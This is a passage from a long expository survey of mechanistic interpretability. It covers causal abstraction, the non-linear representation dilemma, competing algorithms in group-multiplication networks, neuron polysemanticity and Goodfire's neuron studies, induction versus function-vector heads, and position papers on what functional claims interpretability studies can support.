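translation of (the network's state after an intervention) = the algorithm's state after the translated intervention

Researchers patch in activations from other inputs and measure how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. This percentage, called the interchange intervention accuracy, is a more demanding test than a circuit's faithfulness score, because the algorithm has to predict what the network does when the network's intermediate results are wrong for the current input.

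Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the puzzle, no set of neurons matched the two variables directly. The match appeared only after researchers rotated the activation space, so that a variable could be a direction across many neurons. A rotation is a simple, linear, reversible translation between the network and the algorithm, but the theory doesn't require the translation to be linear.

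### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that a perfect match then exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as texts do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
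3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second assumption is the main reason this happens. If every input leaves a unique pattern of activations, a complicated enough translation can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have, even if the network never computes that value. After a patch, it can supply activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

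Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned, using networks trained on a version of the pairs puzzle. They compared rotations with non-linear translations, which were small neural networks. With rotations, the match was much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the variables are easier to find early in the network. With non-linear translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it still exceeded 80% on networks with random weights.

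They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task with Pythia, a family of language models. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". Non-linear translations matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it, though less well, to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. When a model can't do the task, a good match can only come from the translation.

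Learning a perfect translation can still be hard. One algorithm for the pairs puzzle copied the first object and then calculated the answer in a single step. It scored about 50% with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues think this happened because their translating networks were too small.

### Which matches should count?

One response is to allow only linear translations. Results from the largest Pythia model tested give this some support. The model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps. The most powerful non-linear translation scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear one improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit they can't give a formal reason to prefer the linear result.

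A linear rule can also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation vector and its position in the vector's size. No linear translation separates the two. They know of no pretrained large language model found to store an algorithm's variable non-linearly, so the linear rule may be a good working assumption for language models without being part of what it means to implement an algorithm.

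Another response is to ask whether a match still works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues learned a non-linear translation from sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with other names. Someone who understood how a model identifies indirect objects would not need to start again for new names.

Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They accept the theorem, and even accept that a network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each match is a recipe for controlling the network. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. They illustrate this with a circuit for the pairs puzzle that has only two intermediate parts:

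- D₁ is 1 if the first two things are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- D₂ is 1 if the answer to the whole puzzle is "yes", and 0 otherwise.

No part of this circuit records whether the last two things are the same, but they are the same exactly when D₁ = D₂. Comparing D₁ with D₂ therefore translates the circuit into the algorithm with B₁ and B₂, and every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the circuit. However, setting B₁ to 0 requires changing how D₂ works, not just its value. Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit checks each pair and then compares the results.

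Geiger and colleagues trace this hesitation to what people expect an explanation to predict. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we say the child compares two judgements of sameness. We would then expect the child to solve it with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell them apart. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too general. An algorithm supports predictions like this only if new inputs reach the same internal variables, and a contrived translation gives no reason to expect that they will.

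The choice of algorithm also affects what counts as a malfunction, and fit alone can't settle which algorithm should be the standard. A network might follow the B₁ and B₂ algorithm except that it treats one particular pair of different objects as a match. A longer algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, so the response is a mistake only by the standard of the simpler algorithm, which fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

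### Living with several descriptions

It may also be reasonable to accept more than one description. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to control a network may not care which of two equally useful algorithms is the true one. This position is sound while the two agree, but descriptions that fit the same tests can diverge on inputs nobody has tried.

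Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set aside the question of which algorithm a network uses, and ask only whether two networks use the same one. On their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. Each round makes one such comparison for each network, and the score is

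congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which the variant was at least as close. If the variant always wins, s is 2n and the congruity is 0. If it wins only half the time, s equals n and the congruity is 1, because nothing in the activations tells the two networks apart.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its contents. The sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another and only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

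On the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia. A researcher might therefore study Pythia-160M and apply the result to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

The method avoids having to choose among thousands of algorithms, but it still requires other choices. It measures similarity with linear translations, so it would be less reliable for networks that store information in other ways. Someone must also already know which parts matter for the task to be able to alter the others.

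### Two algorithms for multiplying permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about the algorithm in networks they trained themselves. The networks learned to multiply the elements of a group, a mathematical structure whose members combine according to fixed rules. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, in which the product ab means doing b and then a. The network receives a and b and must output the single rearrangement with the same effect.

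In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, ρ(a). The matrices combine as the rearrangements do, so ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network then gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the three matrices cancel out and the trace is as large as it can be. The networks' weights and activations fitted such matrices well, and their outputs followed the formula closely.

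Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and described a different algorithm. They found that neurons respond to which coset a rearrangement belongs to. Cosets are equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, one coset contains the 24 rearrangements that send the first object to the fourth place. If b sends the first object to the second place, and a sends whatever is in the second place to the fourth, then ab, which applies b and then a, belongs to that coset. Combining enough facts of this kind rules out every answer but one.

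A simple example shows why a network's outputs can't show which of the two descriptions is right. Suppose a network gives c one point for every object that c and ab send to the same place. Computing this score requires only facts about blocks. But if ρ(a) is the table of 0s and 1s that records where a sends each object, the score equals the trace in the formula above. A network that multiplies matrices and one that checks memberships would therefore give every answer the same score. Telling them apart requires looking at the intermediate steps, which is why Stander and colleagues examined what individual neurons respond to and tested their account with interventions.

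Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to combine the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024). They found further structure in the networks and tested their description by using it in a mathematical proof of the network's accuracy. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs always establishes the accuracy, but a description that captures how the network works should allow a shorter proof. Where the description leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, which weakens the guarantee.

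Their description gave a proof that ran about three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier descriptions alone. The proof is better evidence than a close fit to the outputs, because it depends on the networks' actual weights. The result suggests that both earlier descriptions were incomplete. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%, perhaps because their description is also incomplete or because the proof was too cautious.

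### Comparing trained networks with random ones

To guard against plausible explanations of untrained networks, Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical test in the dead-salmon paper. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to several copies with random weights, and then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

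With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one random network does as well as the trained one, p rises to 0.095 and the result is no longer statistically significant.

They tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones far better than guessing. But none of the layers did significantly better than the same layers in random networks. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in favourable reviews. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test.

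The test would reject the non-linear matches for the indirect-object task, since they were already perfect in untrained models. It wouldn't distinguish between the two algorithms for multiplying rearrangements, because a random network doesn't multiply them, so either description could easily pass. Méloux and colleagues call the comparison a very low bar.

Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like a figure from a survey. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the smallest average error:

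L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D measures how far apart the two answers are. If exactly one explanation has the smallest error, the problem is identifiable, meaning that enough data could in principle show which explanation that is. The question "How much does ablating this head lower the score of 'Mary'?" is identifiable once the researcher has fixed the sentences and the replacement value. The question "Is this head where the model works out the indirect object?" may not be, because another route through the network could also work it out.

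On this view, there is no single correct explanation of a network. As with causal roles, researchers choose the questions but not which explanation answers them best. If several explanations answer them equally well, or there is too little data to tell them apart, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report them all, as medical researchers report a range for the size of an effect. For the small XOR networks, that could mean reporting thousands of explanations, and researchers could narrow the set only by asking questions to which the explanations give different answers.

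## Does a component do the same thing on every input?

Most questions researchers ask about a network concern a narrow set of inputs. But components run on every input, so the label "name mover" is useful for recipes or computer code only if the heads with that label do the same thing on those inputs. Many components seem to do different things on different inputs, although some of this variety comes from how researchers label them.

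### What activates a neuron and what it adds

In many current language models, an MLP neuron calculates two weighted sums of the numbers in the residual stream, called the gate and the up value. It combines them into one activation, then uses that number to scale a vector w, which it adds to the stream:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up  
output = activation × w

SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. If the gate is 3 and the up value is −2, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron adds about −5.7w. If the gate is −6 instead, the activation is only about 0.03, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

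The vector w is the same for every input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", which pushes the model along one fixed direction in certain contexts. In this narrow sense, a neuron always does the same thing, but when it does so, how strongly, with which sign, and what later layers do with the result all vary with the input.

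Researchers have usually labelled neurons by collecting the texts that activate them most, which doesn't show what the neurons contribute when they activate. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, that adds "John" when a prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron makes the same contribution in both cases, though someone who saw only the two prompts would think it responds to unrelated things. If an engineer labelled it a hacking neuron and removed it, the model might get worse at questions about the Bible.

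A label based only on the output would be incomplete too, because "adds John" leaves out which Johns activate the neuron. But neurons seem much less confusing when we look at their outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions a project that had GPT-4 write short explanations of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

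The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by supposing that networks represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this if each feature is a direction in activation space and the directions overlap slightly. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)  
B = (−0.5, 0.87)  
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying the two activations by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are read at half strength. The arrangement therefore works well if the features rarely occur together.

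The first neuron responds to all three features, which may have nothing in common. If networks work like this, the functions belong to the directions, and it is a mistake to ask what the first neuron does because it is only one coordinate of those directions.

Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition, however. Suppose one neuron's activation is A + B and another's is A − B. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two neurons represent only two features, and a later layer can recover A exactly by adding the activations and halving the result.

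The hypothesis led many researchers to train sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. They then studied those directions instead of the model's neurons. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an MLP's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as an autoencoder's directions do, which weakened the case for replacing the neurons.

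### Goodfire's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he rejects superposition as the explanation of the famous early examples, some of which he had helped to find. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

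Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of them were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as a single neuron for cars where a larger network had neurons for different kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis suggests that they should instead have mixed more unrelated things together.

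Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to neurons that gradually extend what they respond to. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its training history connects these uses, though someone who saw only the trained neuron might think they were unrelated.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba language model, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and researchers couldn't yet explain 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated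 until researchers noticed that the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

In November, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has expert sub-networks like Mixtral's. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a useful description can cover mainly those.

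Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused a neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", the computational roles that the neuron plays. This definition is close to Craver's idea that a part's role is its place in a mechanism. Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for "Tornado".

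Earlier studies found that a polysemantic neuron's strong activations fall into coherent clusters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) hypothesises that each cluster is identified by a small set of other neurons active at the same time, which could allow the network to distinguish the neuron's different uses.

Finally, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in several ways, including these three:

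| Task, given only the description | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token | The most damage from ablating the neuron that a simulation could repair | 73% of that damage repaired |
| Write text that activates the neuron | The strongest activation in a corpus of 10 billion tokens | A stronger activation |

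The first test is fairly easy to pass. "American states" would probably distinguish the Colorado neuron's passages from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would, so passages about Utah would make a better comparison than random text. The simulation is harder to pass because the predicted activations have to work inside the model. But all three tests only check when a neuron is active. In the simulation, the model supplies w and everything after it, so a description of the John neuron could pass without mentioning John. The evidence for what the neurons contribute comes mainly from tracing their circuits.

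### Objections to the neuron studies

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

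Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have a single clear function, but a complete explanation of how the model handles one token would then have to describe all of those functions and how they fit together. Goodfire's figure also leaves out the "shared expert", a sub-network that the model uses for every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts.

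A part of the model called the router decides which experts receive each token. inneratom-ai also found that neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. A neuron that receives mostly cooking texts may look like a recipe detector because the router has already sorted the texts. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested this on the model that Goodfire used, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert it goes to.

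Other researchers doubt that the work changes the outlook for the field. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) investigates this by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

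### A label that fails on another dataset

Whether a neuron seems to have one function can also depend on which texts researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a chosen neuron in the language model BERT. Among 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer seemed to share an obvious theme. But the sentences that activated it most in a different dataset could suggest a different theme.

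Suppose a neuron's activation is s + d, where s measures how much a sentence is about sport and d how much it is about dates. In a collection of sports reports that never mention dates, the sentences that activate the neuron most will all be about sport, while in a collection of historical timelines they will all contain dates. A researcher who sees only one collection might label the neuron as responding only to sport or only to dates. That label is accurate for the collection, so adding more sentences from the same source won't reveal the mistake.

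Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish a direction that corresponds to a concept throughout a dataset from a global direction, which corresponds to it on all inputs. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, which cover only a small part of possible English. A larger corpus, such as Goodfire's 10 billion tokens, makes such mistakes less likely but can still leave out unusual inputs.

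This is the main objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, a writer on LessWrong. People want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations, where ordinary text is a poor guide. testingthewaters suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. A description that still predicted a neuron's activity on such inputs would be much stronger evidence of a stable function.

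### Induction heads and learning from examples

Attention heads are harder to describe than neurons because what they add depends on where they attend. The best-studied case is the induction head. When a token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and raises that token's score. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head raises the score of "Potter". The indirect-object circuit has four induction heads, but there they help signal that a name is repeated.

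*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to perform better. In small models, in-context learning improved at the same point in training as the heads appeared, and removing the heads made it worse. The paper measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

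Many other researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean inferring a rule from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model may infer that it should give opposites and answer "small". The answer doesn't appear in the prompt, so a head that only copies can't supply it directly. Other researchers had found heads whose output seems to encode the rule. Adding these heads' average output to the residual stream can make a model give opposites even without useful examples. Researchers call that average output a function vector, using "function" in the mathematical sense.

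Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. To identify induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples and calculated

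score = P(right answer when the head's output is its average for the task) − P(right answer)

Both probabilities are for the shuffled prompt, which no longer shows the rule, so a high score means that the head's usual output can supply the missing rule.

In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other models, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the function-vector heads also tended to have high induction scores, typically around the 90th to 95th percentile, and vice versa. Removing heads by induction score alone would therefore often remove heads that also carried function vectors.

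In the first round of ablations, removing induction heads made the models worse at learning from ten examples, though removing function-vector heads did more damage. Yin and Steinhardt then removed induction heads but spared any that ranked in the top 2% as function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did considerable damage. The first-round harm from removing induction heads therefore seems to have come mainly from heads that acted as both induction and function-vector heads.

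The older measure, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two measures capture different capacities, so induction heads can matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for the other. The older measure can also improve when a model gets worse. If the losses on the two tokens are 3.0 and 2.5, the gap is 0.5. If an ablation raises them to 3.6 and 2.8, the gap grows to 0.8, even though the model predicts both tokens less well. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, and explained it in a similar way.

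The original finding is still good evidence about small models and about the capacity it measured. In the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for learning from examples. But the general claim that induction heads are what lets language models learn from examples no longer holds.

A head can also change its role during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. If they are right, the heads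 that changed are more like the penguin's wing than the hypothetical head that once predicted word pairs. Training may have first strengthened them because they copied, but they now have a different function.

Alternatively, these heads may still do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is now divided between the two. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage.

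### One function, several or none?

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with brain areas that contribute to many abilities, as the dentate gyrus may. One response is to look for a more abstract function that covers them all. In 2005, Cathy Price and Karl Friston discussed a region of the left fusiform gyrus that is active when people read words and when they do many other tasks. They proposed that it has a single function, sensorimotor integration, which all those tasks require.

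The philosopher Daniel Burnston argued in 2016 that a brain area can have different functions in different contexts. The visual area MT is known for responding to motion, but it also carries information about depth. On Burnston's view, a claim about MT's function should specify the conditions under which it holds. Joseph McCaffrey had argued in 2015 that brain areas are multifunctional in different ways, so the functions of some areas need to be described relative to context, while other areas have one role that many mechanisms use.

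A more sceptical response is to list a part's causal roles and deny that it has any further function. Colin Klein's work supports part of this position. In 2012, Klein objected to Price and Friston that we learn little about cognition from descriptions abstract enough to cover all of a region's activity, and recommended describing functions relative to context instead. In 2017, Klein went further and proposed interpreting brain scans as evidence of which regions make a difference to a mental process, rather than as evidence of where a function is located.

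The Colorado neuron with the rare "Tornado" mode shows what each response would let a researcher predict. Both words end in "ado", so the neuron's single function might be to support words with that ending, in which case it should also respond to "desperado". But Colorado has tornadoes, so the function might instead relate to storms on the American plains, in which case the neuron should respond to text about hail in Kansas. Both hypotheses are useful because a test could show either to be false. If both were false, a researcher could still say that the neuron "supports certain words", but couldn't use that description to predict how it responds to any other word.

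If the neuron's function depends on context, it might support "Colorado" in texts about places and "tornado" in texts about weather. If so, removing it should do different damage in a travel guide than in a storm warning. Because the neuron can only add a multiple of the same vector, any difference in its effect has to come from the size or sign of its activation, or from what later layers do with its output.

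A researcher also needs to identify the context without looking at what the neuron contributes. Otherwise, any exception could be counted as a new context. With Goodfire's method, the researcher could check which earlier neurons are active on a storm warning from Denver, use them to predict the mode, and then ablate the neuron to test the prediction.

A list would record that the neuron helped with "Colorado" in some passages and "Tornado" in others. It would be accurate, and enough for someone who wanted to know which of those passages the model would do worse on without the neuron. But a researcher could use it to predict what the neuron does in a new passage only by assuming that similar passages work in the same way, and deciding which passages are similar already requires a view about context. The list also gives no basis for calling any of the neuron's effects a mistake, whereas the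 context-based account would count it as a mistake if the neuron supported "Tornado" in a travel guide to Denver.

McCaffrey's advice to treat parts differently seems right for networks too. The John neuron's two known uses have an obvious common description, which leads to the risky prediction that the neuron may also help with John Lennon. For the Colorado neuron, a description with two contexts is the better starting point, though a test on "desperado" could change that.

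## What do position papers say interpretability studies may claim?

A researcher who has studied the Colorado neuron could report that it is active in texts about Colorado, that it helps the model produce the word "Colorado", or that its function is to produce that word. These claims require different evidence. Since 2024, researchers and philosophers have published several position papers on how much a study has to show to support each kind of claim.

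### Finding parts and describing them

Martina Vilas and colleagues argued in 2024 that interpretability faces problems that first arose in cognitive neuroscience, and they proposed a general framework for building mechanistic explanations of AI systems. Hu and colleagues consider this a high-level attempt to connect results with mechanisms, but think researchers still lack a general logic for getting from results to mechanisms.

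Also in 2024, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that explaining a network one piece at a time doesn't show how the whole works. They want researchers to uncover the network's functional organisation the way life scientists do, by coordinating different kinds of experiment and refining their theories as results come in. By that standard, a single ablation study can't establish a functional claim, though it can contribute to one.

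In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee Sharkey and colleagues separate interpretability into three steps: dividing a network into components, describing what each component does, and validating the description. Validation must be separate because a description usually fits the data that suggested it, as the BERT neuron's apparent theme did.

Iwan Williams and colleagues set a standard close to Craver's in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They say researchers should identify internal components and show that these play well-defined causal roles in what the whole system does. That requires studying the system's behaviour as well as its internal workings, and a benchmark score is not enough. They recommend looking at unusual cases, patterns of breakdown and other behavioural signs of a particular algorithm. The extra errors that GPT-2 small makes when both names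 occur twice are one such sign.

Williams and colleagues reject the idea, which they find in *Open Problems*, that a network has natural divisions that researchers should follow. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the correct one. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain area, but it also has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a division of a network by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the network. If they are right, a functional claim depends on which parts, as well as which capacity, researchers choose.

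Position papers also warn that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. "The model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature" may mean only that some direction is active when the bridge comes up, or it may mean, much more strongly, that the direction has the function of carrying information about the bridge.

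### One ideal explanation?

While Williams and colleagues allow for several good ways to divide a network, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour. They call it the ur-explanation. Other explanations are "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that they match it step by step. If sᵢ is the activity that an explanation predicts at layer i, and xᵢ is the network's actual activity there, then across the chosen inputs

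sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

Explanatory faithfulness is a stricter test than the faithfulness score of the indirect-object circuit, which compares only outputs. Suppose a network multiplies 6 by 7, and someone explains this as repeated addition. The explanation gives the right output, 42, but it also implies running totals of 7, 14, 21 and so on. If nothing in the network corresponds to these totals, the explanation isn't explanatorily faithful.

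The formula is hard to apply because it requires translating running totals into activations, and a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm match, as with causal abstraction. An exact copy of the network would also satisfy the formula perfectly while explaining nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can exclude the copy because they hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. They would need another rule to exclude contrived translations.

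"A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability" defines the field in a way that excludes claims about purpose. Under its definition, a valid explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace the causes of its behaviour from beginning to end, and be falsifiable. The paper contrasts such explanations with "telic" ones, which appeal to a thing's purpose. The claim "this head is for copying names" could therefore be true without being a finding of mechanistic interpretability.

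But purpose seems to return in their account of representation, which they adapt from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. For example, a probe might read a prompt's language from a model's activations, and erasing that information might make the model's answers worse. Patching in activations from a French prompt might then make the model answer an English question in French, which would show that later layers treat the signal as a sign of French. But calling this a misrepresentation also assumes that the signal is supposed to match the prompt, and causal facts alone don't establish what it is supposed to match.

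Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that a language model only assigns probabilities to tokens, while the system built around it chooses tokens and may run tools or combine several models. A feature inside the model may be little more than a pointer to something elsewhere in the system, such as a file where an agent keeps its notes. What the feature contributes to the agent's behaviour then also depends on the file.

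They agree with Williams and colleagues that the best explanation depends on what people want it for. Someone who wants to roughly steer a model can accept a cruder account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. A researcher who assigns a function should therefore state how precise the claim is and by what measure.

### From information to organisation

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues published the most detailed rules. They set out five principles, all subject to the caveat that every inference depends on how researchers made the measurement, as activation patching shows. Images meant to show what a vision model responds to can also look convincing but have little connection with its computation.

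One principle is to treat the choice of what to study, such as single neurons or whole populations, as a hypothesis. Finding an interesting neuron does not establish that the model organises the behaviour by neurons. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers can read details of an animal's task from the activity of many neurons even after excluding those that individually respond to those details. Hu and colleagues suggest checking neighbouring levels. Researchers who find a selective neuron can check whether the computation survives in the rest of the population, and those who find a pattern across a population can check whether a few neurons are enough to explain the behaviour.

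A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models can similarly encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. To show that a model uses some information, a researcher can remove or change it and see whether later computations change as expected. A feature's downstream connections may also provide evidence of use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that these connections predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

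Hu and colleagues want researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, and to derive predictions from this, before they move from claiming causal relevance to claiming a causal role. The predictions should cover where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay much the same. The experiment that separated the S-inhibition heads' two signals comes close to meeting this demand.

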